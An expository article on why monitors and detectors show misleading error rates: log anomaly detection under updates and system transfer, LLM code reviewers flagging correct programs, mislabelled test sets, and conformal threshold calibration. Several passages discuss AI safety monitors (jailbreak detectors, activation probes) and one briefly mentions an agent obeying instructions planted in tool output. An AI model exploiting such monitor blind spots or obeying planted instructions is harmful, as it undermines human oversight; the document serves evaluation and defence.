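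The LogRobust detector converts each log template into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its words. If a message gains a few words, its numbers should stay close to those of the original, so the detector doesn't treat it as new. LogRobust also learns to give more weight to some messages in a sequence than to others.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training five detectors on HDFS logs and then adding or removing words in some of the log templates. The table gives false positives, then misses, both calculated from the published precision and recall.

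| Detector | Original logs | 5% of templates altered | 20% of templates altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | <0.1% / 8% | 5.5% / 8% | 27% / 13% |
| Support vector machine | <0.1% / 6% | 3.4% / 4% | 18% / 11% |
| Invariant mining | <0.1% / 12% | 0.3% / 44% | 0.2% / 57% |
| Principal component analysis | 1.1% / 4% | 0.1% / 34% | 0.2% / 59% |
| LogRobust | <0.1% / 0% | <0.1% / 9% | <0.1% / 19% |

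The first two detectors learn from labelled examples of normal and anomalous logs, and altered wording mainly made them raise false alarms. The next two learn without labels, and they mainly missed more faults. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since a detector trained without labels should flag new wording as anomalous. The results partly reflect a workaround that Zhang and colleagues used because the four older methods could not accept unseen templates. They counted all unseen templates as a single extra type.

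Error rates also depended on the kind of change. Invariant mining looks for fixed relationships between message counts, such as one "closed" for every "opened". Altered wording had barely affected its false positive rate, but when Zhang and colleagues deleted, repeated or reordered messages in 5% of the sequences, it flagged about half of all normal sequences.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors on logs changed by real updates, training them on one day of the Microsoft logs in June 2018 and testing them on a day in July. Logistic regression missed 63% of the anomalies and the support vector machine missed 74%, although both had mainly produced false alarms on the altered HDFS logs. LogRobust missed only 1%, but 31% of its alarms were false. An operator therefore cannot assume that an update will mainly cause false alarms, or that tests with artificial changes will show which error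 to expect.

Later researchers have continued to use artificial changes. *EvLog* (2023), which works without a parser, injected unseen messages and altered sequences at rates of up to 30%. Shetaia and Kauffman instead split each of 16 public datasets chronologically and used patterns from the first half to parse the second. Parsing accuracy fell by only 1.5% on average, but this test did not measure false alarms or misses.

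### Moving a detector to another system

A new system has no history of labelled faults, so several groups have tried training a detector on an established system and transferring it to the new one. Switching systems is a bigger change than an update because the messages, normal behaviour and faults can all differ.

*FusionLog* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares many detectors on logs from HDFS (file storage), BGL (a supercomputer) and OpenStack (cloud software). It reports results under headings such as "OpenStack to BGL", but some of the detectors were trained only on the target system. Their scores are therefore identical under "HDFS to BGL" and "OpenStack to BGL", and do not measure transfer from one system to another.

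LogRobust appears in several versions, so readers can compare the effects of different training logs with the same method and target. Each cell gives precision, then the detection rate.

| LogRobust's training logs | Tested on BGL | Tested on HDFS |
|---|---|---|
| Fully labelled logs from the target system | 98% / 91% | 83% / 99% |
| HDFS only (for BGL) or BGL only (for HDFS) | 39% / 94% | 2% / 62% |
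| OpenStack only | 34% / 57% | 0.6% / 61% |

Representing log messages by the meaning of their words was enough to handle many small edits, but not a change to a different system. When LogRobust moved from HDFS logs to BGL logs, it still caught most anomalies, but most of its alarms were false. When it moved from OpenStack to BGL, it also missed 43% of the anomalies.

MetaLog, a detector designed to transfer between systems, made different errors on different targets. When trained on labelled logs from the two other systems and none from the target, it missed more than 99% of the anomalies in BGL. In HDFS, it caught 81%, but only 3% of its alarms were correct. Adding a few labelled anomalies from the target greatly increased detection in the transfer from HDFS to BGL. MetaLog caught 89% of anomalies when its training data included 1% of BGL's anomalous sequences, and 4% when the only BGL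 sequences included were normal.

These results are not enough to calculate false positive rates, because the share of anomalies in the test sets is unclear. The 0.6% precision in the table is possible only if anomalies made up about 1% or less of that test set, well below their share of the full HDFS dataset.

Duan, He and colleagues (2025) give the mix for two of their targets in *LogAction*. They tested the LogTransfer detector after giving it labels for a small share of each target's logs.

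| Transfer | Anomalies in the test set | Precision | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper to BGL | 25% | 93% | 2.5% | 96% |
| BGL to Thunderbird | 5% | 75% | 1.6% | 87% |

The detector wrongly flags a smaller share of normal sequences on Thunderbird, another supercomputer, but its precision is much lower there, mainly because anomalies are rarer.

The choice of source system can also change the miss rate on a single target. Duan and colleagues' own detector, LogAction, caught 94% of the anomalies in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, after training on Thunderbird, but only 68% after training on BGL. Precision was 99% or higher both times, so an operator who checked only the alarms would not have noticed the difference. LogAction's average F1 across six transfers rose from 64% with no labels from the target to 93% when people had labelled 2% of the target's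 training logs.

### Shared and system-specific messages

Some of what a detector learns on one system transfers better to another because both log similar events. *Generality Is Not Enough* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of time limits. BGL logs contain the message `job * timed out`, and HDFS logs contain a message that a monitor "timed out" on a block of data. A detector trained to treat one as a sign of trouble may recognise the other. But some messages have no equivalent in the other system, such as those in BGL about a "bad cable" going into a particular card and those in HDFS about changes to the position of data within a file.

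FusionLog separates the two groups automatically. It compares each message in the new system with every message in the old one and records the closest match in meaning. It classifies each sequence by its least familiar message, so one report of a bad cable is enough to make the whole sequence system-specific.

In the transfer from HDFS to BGL, a small model trained to find patterns common to both systems had an F1 above 93% on the shared group and 54% on the system-specific group. In the system-specific group, it missed 54% of the anomalies, and a third of its alarms were false. The gap is evidence that unfamiliar messages cause much of the difficulty, but it is not conclusive, because nobody checked the sorting by hand and the two groups may contain different proportions of anomalies.

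To improve the small model, Zhao and colleagues had a large language model label the system-specific sequences. They kept a label only if the small model confidently agreed, retrained the small model on those sequences, and repeated the process with a lower confidence requirement. After the last round, they used the language model's labels for the remaining sequences. The small model's miss rate on system-specific logs fell from 54% to 12%, and the share of its alarms that were false fell from 33% to 9%.

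Zhao and colleagues describe this as working with no labels from the target system, but in transfers from OpenStack, the unlabelled training logs from the target contained equal numbers of normal and anomalous sequences. Selecting such a sample requires knowing which sequences are anomalous, and a new deployment would lack that knowledge. An earlier method, presented in *ZeroLog* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025), used the same kind of balanced sample. Both methods could do worse in a real system, where anomalies might make up 1% of the logs.

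### Language models as detectors

A language model can read raw log lines without a parser, which removes parsing as a source of error. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.95 on standard datasets for several detectors based on fine-tuned language models, including some that need no parser. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists adaptability to changing logs as an advantage of language models.

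But understanding a message is not enough for a model to judge whether the event is normal for a particular system. In the FusionLog comparison, the detector RAGLog used a language model to judge log sequences from HDFS and BGL. Without examples from the target system, it caught every anomaly, but about half of its alarms were false. When it could look up similar sequences in a labelled 10% of the target's logs, only 15% to 19% of its alarms were false, and it still caught about 98% of the anomalies.

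Those examples also need to stay current. If an update changes what is normal, a language model that consults old examples could make the same mistakes as a detector trained on them. The comparison did not include an update, so this is an inference.

Direct research on the question is recent. Hadadi, Xu and Bianculli (2026), in *LLM meets ML*, argue that testing detection on unstable logs is more realistic than the usual tests but has received too little attention. *Evaluating Language Models For Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs* (2025) reports that Hadadi's group tested older methods and language models on logs with deleted, repeated or reordered events, and noted that many language models hallucinate when logs differ greatly from their training data. The paper also cites a systematic review that lists log instability as an unresolved problem for language models.

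### Do old systems' irregular logs raise false alarms?

Old systems often have untidy logs. Different teams may have added messages over decades, each team using its own date format and vocabulary. Such logs seem likely to cause more false alarms, but none of these studies compares old systems with new ones.

The closest evidence comes from DeepParse. In the industrial partner's logs, several modules wrote to one file at once, with different date formats and stray line breaks. Better parsing reduced false alarms, so parsing mistakes had evidently caused some of them. However, Shetaia and Kauffman do not give the system's age, and they attribute the irregularities to teams developing their logging conventions independently, which can also happen in new software.

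They describe these logs as considerably more challenging than public benchmarks, but by their own figures, Drain found the exact template for 89% and 85% of messages in the partner's logs, compared with an average of 34% across the 16 public datasets. The partner's logs may have been difficult in ways that parsing accuracy does not measure. For example, when modules write to the same file, their messages can appear in a different order each time, and a detector may treat a harmless new order as an anomaly.

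An older system could also produce fewer false alarms. The Microsoft service produced so many new sequences because developers updated it every week. A system that nobody has modified for years may have ugly logs that hardly ever change, and a detector's training data would already include their odd date formats and inconsistent wording. The risk of false alarms would then be greatest after someone modernised the system and before the operator recalibrated the detector, because the tidier logs would differ from the training data.

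Researchers could measure the effect of irregular formatting by copying one system's logs, making the dates and wording in the copy consistent, and training the same detector separately on each version. Testing both detectors on the same normal and anomalous events would show how much irregularity alone affects false positives and misses. Testing each detector on the other version would show the effect of a change in format.

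## Test sets that misstate error rates

A monitor can appear to do worse on one class of artifact because of how researchers built the test. Some labels may be wrong, the test's faults may be easier to spot than real ones, or the test set may contain clues unrelated to the faults.

### How wrong labels inflate false positives

Suppose a test set contains 200 programs labelled sound, but 20 of them have faults that nobody noticed. A monitor flags 5% of truly sound programs and 95% of faulty ones. It flags 9 of the 180 sound programs and 19 of the 20 mislabelled ones, so the researchers count 28 false positives in 200 programs, a rate of 14%. In general:

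measured false positive rate = (1 − m) × F + m × H

Here m is the share of artifacts labelled sound that are actually faulty, F is the true false positive rate, and H is the monitor's detection rate on the mislabelled artifacts.

The error raises the measured rate most for good monitors. A monitor with the same true rate of 5% that caught only half of the hidden faults would have a measured rate of 9.5%, so it would look better than the one that caught nearly all of them.

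Wrong labels can also make a monitor's error rates appear to differ between classes. If 2% of the Python programs labeled sound and 15% of the Java programs labeled sound were faulty, the monitor in the example would seem to have a false positive rate of 6.8% in Python and 18.5% in Java, although its true rate is 5% in both.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that language models flag a large share of correct programs. They tested five models on short Python functions from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each function had a version labelled correct and a version with a bug. The model saw the written requirement and one version, and had to say whether the code met the requirement. It could not run the code.

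GPT-4o flagged 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, and 73.2% when also asked to explain any objection and propose a fix. Its misses among the 164 buggy programs fell only from four to none.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) averaged these results over all five models and three benchmarks. The explain-and-fix prompt raised false positives from 41.9% to 60.7% and lowered misses from 11.5% to 7.9%. By the formulas, d' fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 and c from −0.5 to −0.8. The longer prompt therefore made the models more likely to flag code but no better at telling sound code from faulty code.

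Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the models' reasons for flagging correct programs. In about 48% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic. In 14% it relied on an invented requirement, and in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" instead of "at most". Jin and Chen assumed that every objection was mistaken because the labels described the programs as correct.

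### Tests that never ran

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the study with six newer models, using the original programs and prompts, and checked the labels. The test file for each MBPP program defined a function containing three checks of the program's output, but nothing called that function. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag made the checks run, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed, and none of those labelled buggy did.

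The missing checks also weakened a filter that Jin and Chen had proposed as a remedy. The filter runs the model's suggested fix and overturns the flag if, for example, the fix behaves just like the original program. In the replication, it wrongly overturned eight flags on buggy MBPP programs when the checks did not run, and none when they did.

Repeated programs magnified the label errors. The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different tasks, so eight reference programs that failed stronger tests were counted 46 times in total. Some labels were wrong in the other direction. In 28 cases, a "buggy" program differed from an apparently correct one only in its indentation, which the prompt told the model to ignore. A model that followed this instruction and judged the program correct was scored as missing a bug.

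Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available and dropped programs with disputed or uncheckable labels. Adding Java translations of the HumanEval tasks brought the audited set to 1,036 programs, 424 of them labelled correct. But 79 of those 424 later turned out to fail on inputs that their requirements allowed. For example, one task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, the program labelled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

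The models' objections helped to expose these defects. In a systematic check of flagged programs, Farrag confirmed 39 new defects, 29 of which a model had already pointed out. In 82 cases, a proposed fix and a supposedly correct Python program gave different outputs on a generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in two.

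### Four versions of the false positive rate

The table shows how the measured rate changes with the models, the programs and the labels. The adjudicated set leaves out the 79 defective programs and restores a few programs that the tests had wrongly excluded.

| Models and programs | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, programs as released | 41.9% | 60.7% |
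| Farrag's six models, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, 1,036 audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, 961 adjudicated programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models are a likely cause of the fall from 60.7% to 20.3%, although the sampling settings and system prompts also changed. Wrong labels cannot explain the fall, because the programs and scoring were the same both times. They also cannot explain most of the original 60.7%. Even if a quarter of the programs had been defective and the original models had flagged all of them, they would still have flagged about 48% of the rest.

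On the three Python benchmarks, weighted equally, the audit reduced the explain-and-fix rate from 20.3% to about 14.1%. The 16.0% figure for the full audited set is not directly comparable with 20.3%, because it includes Java and is averaged differently.

The effect of hidden defects is clearest in the last step. With the explain-and-fix prompt, the models raised about 400 flags on programs labelled correct in the audited set. The published rates imply that roughly 280 of those flags were on programs that were actually defective.

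The adjudicated rates may be too low because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had flagged, but the effect is probably small. If a tenth of the remaining "correct" programs had defects that every model overlooked, the true explain-and-fix rate would be about 6.6% instead of 5.9%. The definition of a defect matters more. Some programs fail only at numeric limits, for example when a whole number becomes too large for Java to store. Counting 29 such programs as correct raises the rates to 5.0% and 8.7%.

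If 10% of submitted programs were faulty, an operator planning from the audited labels would expect 59% of explain-and-fix flags to be false, but one planning from the adjudicated labels would expect only 35%.

### Effects that shrink when the labels improve

Jin and Chen found that prompting for an explanation and a fix raised false positives by 18.8 percentage points. The effect remains after the correction but is much smaller, at 5.4 points on the audited set and 2.2 points on the adjudicated set (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2).

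Farrag showed the models what the program returned for each example in the requirement. This lowered false positives by 1.5 points on the audited set but by only 0.4 points on the adjudicated set, a difference that could be due to chance.

The audited results also show a gap between languages, much of which may come from unequal checking of the programs. With the explain-and-fix prompt, the models flagged 21.5% of the "correct" Java programs from HumanEval and 8.8% of the "correct" Python programs for the same tasks. The Python programs had to pass an expanded set of tests, which 17 of the 164 failed, while the Java programs had to pass only the benchmark's own tests, which none failed. Of the 39 defects later confirmed in flagged programs, 28 were in Java translations. Many arose from differences between the languages, such as how they handle large integers or the remainders of negative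 numbers.

### Real and artificial bugs

Even with perfect labels, a test can understate misses if its faults are too easy to find. Researchers often create faulty programs by mutation, which automatically makes one small change to a correct program, such as swapping "and" for "or".

Mahmud, whose Verilog reviewers flagged many sound modules but missed few faulty ones, compared mutants with real bugs in 42 circuit designs. The real bugs were mistakes language models made when writing the circuits. Each of the 12 reviewers judged a real bug, a mutant and the same sound module for every design, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of fault.

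| | Real bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Sound modules flagged | 22.0% | 20.6% |

An operator who relied on the mutants would expect the monitor to miss one bug in 56, but it would miss one real bug in 18. The false positive rate barely changed because both test sets used the same correct modules. Mahmud suggests that a mutation changes one visible symbol, while a language model's mistake is part of code that the model wrote to look right.

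Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, accounts for nine of the 28 misses on real bugs and four of the nine on mutants. Without it, the miss rates are about 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for mutants, so the difference does not depend on that reviewer. The evidence is limited to 42 small designs, and several reviewers may have missed the same few bugs. The type of mutation also matters, since six of the ten misses in a larger set of 50 mutants involved swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression.

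Farrag's data suggest the same. With the explain-and-fix prompt, the models missed only about 1% of the bugs that the benchmarks supplied, but the published rates imply that they missed roughly 40% of the defects hidden in "correct" programs, or 30% excluding defects at numeric limits. The hidden defects may be unusually subtle, since the benchmarks' tests had not caught them.

### Faulty modules that were sound

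Wrong labels can inflate miss rates as well as false positive rates. Mahmud initially had 120 pairs of modules, but in six of them the "buggy" module was equivalent to the sound one and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Those six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses, and removing them cut the average miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

The six pairs had also made it look as if miss rates depended on which generator wrote the code. Most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs written by one specially trained code generator. All of these apparent misses came from three modules that had correct logic but contained an explicit time delay. Nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of that generator's seven real bugs.

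### A clue that two AI judges overlooked

Xu's test of monitors for data leaks depends on some leaks being impossible to detect from a single exchange. In the first version, Xu wrote two values by hand for each of 40 kinds of personal detail, one belonging to the user and the other to a different customer. Two leading language models both rated all 40 pairs as plausible and free of clues that would reveal a leak.

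A count showed that they were wrong. In 28 pairs, one value was larger, later or of a higher grade, and in 25 of those it belonged to the other customer. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating high values as suspect, without any evidence of a leak. Each pair may have looked reasonable on its own, since the bias was visible only across the set.

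Xu replaced the pairs with values assigned at random, and three findings fell:

- One model had scored 50% whatever help it received, so it seemed impossible to improve. On the repaired test it reached 79%.
- Reasoning had appeared to make monitoring worse, but the comparison reversed.
- Models had appeared to reach 90% when given the user's true stored value. The figure fell to 68.2%, because they had partly been relying on the size of the values instead of comparing them.

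The 50% score shows that a stray clue does not always make monitors look better. Xu later withdrew a fourth finding for a different reason. The finding was that the monitors' shortfall had nothing to do with capability, but telling the models what to check had closed only part of the gap.

### Flaws in the standard log datasets

Many results on log anomaly detectors come from a few public datasets, especially HDFS and BGL. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examined six such datasets. It found that simple methods could catch most of the anomalies, and that most anomalies did not depend on the order of events, which many detectors are designed to learn.

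The code repository *anomaly detection log datasets* gives the error rates of several simple rules, each learned from about 1% of the normal data.

| Dataset | Rule | Anomalies caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | Flag a session containing a type of event absent from the training data | 36.0% | 0.02% |
| HDFS | Flag a session whose count of each type of event is unlike any in the training data | 99.0% | 0.25% |
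| BGL | Flag a line whose type of event is absent from the training data | 99.95% | 0.11% |

A high score on BGL may therefore show only that a detector flags new types of message. Such a detector could raise many false alarms in a live system, where a harmless update can also add new message types. The BGL rule avoided this problem partly because its training lines came from random points throughout the log, so they included normal messages from later periods.

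HDFS is also highly repetitive. Its 575,061 sessions contain only 666 different combinations of event counts, and the most common combination accounts for more than half of all sessions. Of the anomalous sessions, 316 (1.9%) have exactly the same event counts as sessions labelled normal, so a detector that uses only the counts cannot classify both groups correctly. In addition, one copy of HDFS lacks some of the original lines, and two copies of BGL have different labels for some lines.

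Repetition makes a random split between training and test data misleading. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* reports that 99.95% of the HDFS test sessions in one random split had the same event counts as a training session. The study also used stricter splits. All HDFS sessions with identical counts went on the same side of the split, and the BGL detectors were trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest.

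The table gives average precision, which is 1 if a detector ranks every anomaly above every normal case and close to the prevalence of anomalies if it ranks cases at random. XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Detector | HDFS, random split | HDFS, identical counts kept together | BGL, random split | BGL, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
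| XGBoost on event counts | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| XGBoost on the meaning of messages | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

The choice of split changes which detector scores best. On the random splits, the three detectors are nearly tied. Logistic regression leads on the stricter HDFS split but comes last when BGL is split by time. The HDFS averages are uncertain because scores varied widely between the five ways of dividing the sessions.

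A random split is a reasonable test for a system that will keep repeating the same behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how a detector will treat behaviour it has not seen. In the BGL split by time, 1,222 of the 2,746 log templates first appeared in the test period, so the split tests the effect of new templates as well as the loss of repeated patterns. These scores do not include false positive or miss rates, so they do not show which error grew.

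### Checking whether an effect is real

Suppose a monitor flags 15% of the sound programs written in an old style and 5% of those in a modern style. To test whether style is the cause, an operator could run the monitor on matched sound and faulty programs in both styles. The operator should first try a crude rule on these programs, such as flagging the longer version of each. If the rule beats chance, the set contains a clue that the monitor could also use.

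The labels need equally careful checking in both styles. The operator should confirm that the tests run by giving them a program that ought to fail, and should inspect a random sample of both the programs the monitor passed and those it flagged. A modest number of labelling errors could account for the whole difference in measured false positive rates. Suppose the monitor's true false positive rate is 5% in both styles and it catches 95% of hidden faults. If 11% of the old programs labelled sound are actually faulty, the measured rate for that style would be about 15%.

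The faults should come from the organisation's own past bugs where possible, with the repaired program as the sound version of each. Artificial faults help cover rare problems, but the monitor's miss rate on them should be reported separately.

The operator should also report both error rates for each style, to help distinguish a shifted criterion from poorer discrimination. Programs wrongly labelled "sound" can make discrimination look poorer than it is, because they raise false positives and leave misses unchanged, so the operator needs the label audit to rule out mislabelling.

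## Setting thresholds across deployments

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 sound code changes, 9,000 to modern code and 1,000 to legacy code. With the same threshold for both, it wrongly flags 1% of the modern changes and 9.2% of the legacy ones, or about 90 and 92 false alarms. The legacy changes are a tenth of the total but produce about half of the false alarms.

The table compares three ways of setting thresholds for the monitor in the earlier worked example, where d' is 3 and every artifact in one class, whether sound or faulty, scores one standard deviation higher. The figures are illustrative.

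| Threshold | Modern code: false positives / misses | Legacy code: false positives / misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, set on modern code | 1% / 25% | 9.2% / 4.7% | 182 |
| Shared, raised until the overall false positive rate is 1% | 0.5% / 34% | 5.6% / 8% | 100 |
| Separate for each class | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 100 |

Raising the shared threshold meets the 1% target on average, but legacy code still produces 56 of the 100 false alarms, and the monitor now misses a third of the faults in modern code. Separate thresholds produce the same number of false alarms and equalise both error rates across legacy and modern code, but the monitor then misses more of the faults in legacy code.

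### One threshold on different traffic

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) test a monitor that reads the internal activity of Reflection AI's Beam model to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. They set its thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of the benign traces in a validation set. It flagged 5.4% of the benign traces in the whole test set, but the rate depended heavily on where the traces came from.

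| Source of the sound traces | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Automated red teaming (simulated attackers) | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security testing company | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan rate is very uncertain, because the published percentages imply that the monitor flagged 11 of only 57 traces. The deployment rate, about 126 of 1,818, is more certain and still 12 times the rate on coding sessions. A company whose users only write ordinary software could lower the threshold and catch more misuse within the same 5% limit.

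Curated test data can give a poor estimate of a detector's false positive rate in deployment. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate closer to the target, but at the new threshold the detector mostly missed some types of attack.

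Raising a monitor's threshold can eliminate most of its detections without keeping false positives at the target rate on new traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compared the text of AI agents' replies. Its threshold was high enough that it flagged none of 192 sound replies from either of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 sound replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. On the first model, the higher threshold also reduced the number of faults it caught from 11 of 19 to 1. Because the templates and formats changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

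### Calibrating a threshold on sound cases

For each class of artifact, an operator can set a threshold in four steps.

1. Collect n sound artifacts from the class that nobody used to train or tune the monitor.
2. Run the monitor on them and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a limit α for the false positive rate, and take the score ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
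4. Flag a new artifact only if its score is higher than the threshold.

With 499 sound artifacts and a 1% limit on false alarms, the rank is 500 × 0.99 = 495, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. A new sound artifact could take any of 500 places in the ranking, and the monitor flags it only if it ranks in the top five. If every place is equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is 5/500, or 1%.

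Statisticians call this method conformal calibration. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses the same rank to calibrate sound and faulty cases separately. The method guarantees that a new sound artifact has at most a probability α of scoring above the threshold. This holds for any score distribution, any monitor, however inaccurate, and any finite n large enough to give a threshold.

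The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the new artifact and the n calibration artifacts are equally likely to arrive in any order. The assumption fails if developers change their coding style after calibration, or if the operator calibrates on unusually easy cases.

For a limit of 1%, the operator needs at least 99 sound artifacts. With only 98, the formula sets the threshold at the 99th score, which doesn't exist. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives the same minimum for each group and shows that a smaller sample forces the most extreme threshold, which for a monitor means flagging nothing.

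*SynthSentry* (2026), which tests a detector for AI-generated text in training data, shows the danger of ignoring this minimum. It fitted the detector to 15 documents from each domain and first set the threshold using those same documents. The detector then flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical texts, against a target of 5%. Tightening the target to 1% barely helped, probably because 15 scores include too few extreme values to set a stricter threshold. Calibrating on 100 separate documents, with a more careful estimate of the threshold, brought the false positive rate close to the target on structured text. Most of the documents came from templates, so these results are weak evidence about real legal or clinical writing.

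### How many cases are enough?

Even with 99 cases, the 1% limit holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The threshold is the highest of the 99 scores, which could be unusually low by chance. The actual false positive rate has a 37% chance (0.99^99) of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

Experiments show a similar spread. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) repeated a calibration on 20 random splits of 200 and 800 cases. The target was 5% each time, but the measured rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%. Sampling alone can produce a spread of about that size.

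An operator who wants more confidence in one particular threshold needs more cases. If the true false positive rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 299 independent sound cases would be at most 0.99^299, or 4.95%. So 299 cases without a false alarm support a 95% upper bound of 1%. This applies to a threshold chosen beforehand, and also to one placed at the highest of 299 calibration scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general rule:

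n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 cases.

Estimating the rate accurately takes a far larger sample. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the sample size needed to estimate a rate p with a relative margin of error r as approximately 4 ÷ (r²p).

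| Sound cases | What they support for a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 99 | A threshold whose rate is at most 1% on average over calibration sets |
| 299, with no false alarm | 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% |
| 1,600 | An estimate of the rate to within about half a percentage point |

In the second row, the threshold is the highest of 299 scores. This gives an expected false positive rate of only 0.33%, so the monitor misses more faults than it would at 1%. With 473 cases, using the second-highest score gives the same 95% confidence, and larger samples allow a threshold closer to the one that gives exactly 1%.

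The cases also have to be independent. If an agent attempts a task ten times, the ten traces share the same request and files, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent cases. The operator should choose one unit, such as a task or a session, and calibrate on the highest score within it, because false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, missed its 5% target when its developers calibrated it on separate windows of data, since each verdict affected which windows went into the history for the next verdict. It met the target when they calibrated it on each machine's whole history.

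### The guarantee does not limit misses

A monitor that scored artifacts at random would satisfy the conformal guarantee. At a 1% limit, it would flag 1% of the sound artifacts and miss 99% of the faulty ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes the same point about thresholds set on safe cases alone.

Gao found an extreme example while testing monitors that read an agent's internal activity after someone planted instructions in a tool's output. One version ranked a random unsafe run above a random safe one 92% of the time, but at the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. The 92% score averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that would cause far too many false alarms.

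An operator can limit misses by applying the same method to faulty artifacts. To miss at most 5%, the operator sorts the scores of n faulty cases, finds the score ranked 0.05(n+1) from the bottom, rounded down, and flags any artifact that scores at or above it. This needs at least 19 faulty cases and assumes that future faults will resemble them, which fails when a new kind of attack appears.

### The argument for separate thresholds

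The argument that each class should have its own threshold rests on four premises.

1. The operator knows an artifact's class before the monitor scores it.
2. Sound artifacts in that class will keep getting scores like those in the calibration set.
3. The operator has enough labelled cases from the class.
4. The party under inspection cannot choose its class.

If all four hold, separate calibration limits the false positive rate in each class, whereas a shared threshold limits only the average. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows the difference in particle physics. The study divided ordinary background events into six ranges and gave each event a p-value. P-values for such events should average 0.5. The averages ran from 0.66 in the lowest range to 0.33 in the highest with pooled calibration, but stayed at 0.5 in all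 six with separate calibration.

The first premise fails when classes overlap, as when one change edits both modern and legacy files. The operator can handle this by flagging such a change only if its score is above both thresholds. This cannot raise the false positive rate in either class, but it increases misses.

Gao's results show how the second premise can fail. A threshold calibrated on 100 sound cases for a 10% false positive rate flagged 14 of 75 sound test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would have had a 0.17% chance of occurring. Some difference between the two sets of tasks had therefore changed the scores.

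One objection to the third premise is that the classes most in need of their own threshold are often small. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent sound cases, but even a 10% limit with 95% confidence requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no false alarms only because it could not raise any alarms.

Partial pooling is a compromise for small classes:

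threshold = w × class threshold + (1 − w) × shared threshold

The weight w is close to 1 for a large class and close to 0 for a small one. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses this approach for survey groups of 32 to 355 people, because thresholds based on the smallest groups were unstable. In the example at the start of this section, the shared threshold is 2.33 and the ideal threshold for legacy code is 3.33. If an operator with 100 legacy cases set w to one half, the threshold would be 2.83, and the false positive rate on legacy code would be 3.4%. That is lower than the 9.2% under the shared threshold, but the rate is no longer guaranteed to be below 1%.

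Another option is to merge similar small classes. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) suggests about 100 cases per group for a stable threshold. It also points out that the guarantee then covers the merged group as a whole, not each class within it. If COBOL and Fortran share a threshold, the false positive rate could be too high on one and too low on the other.

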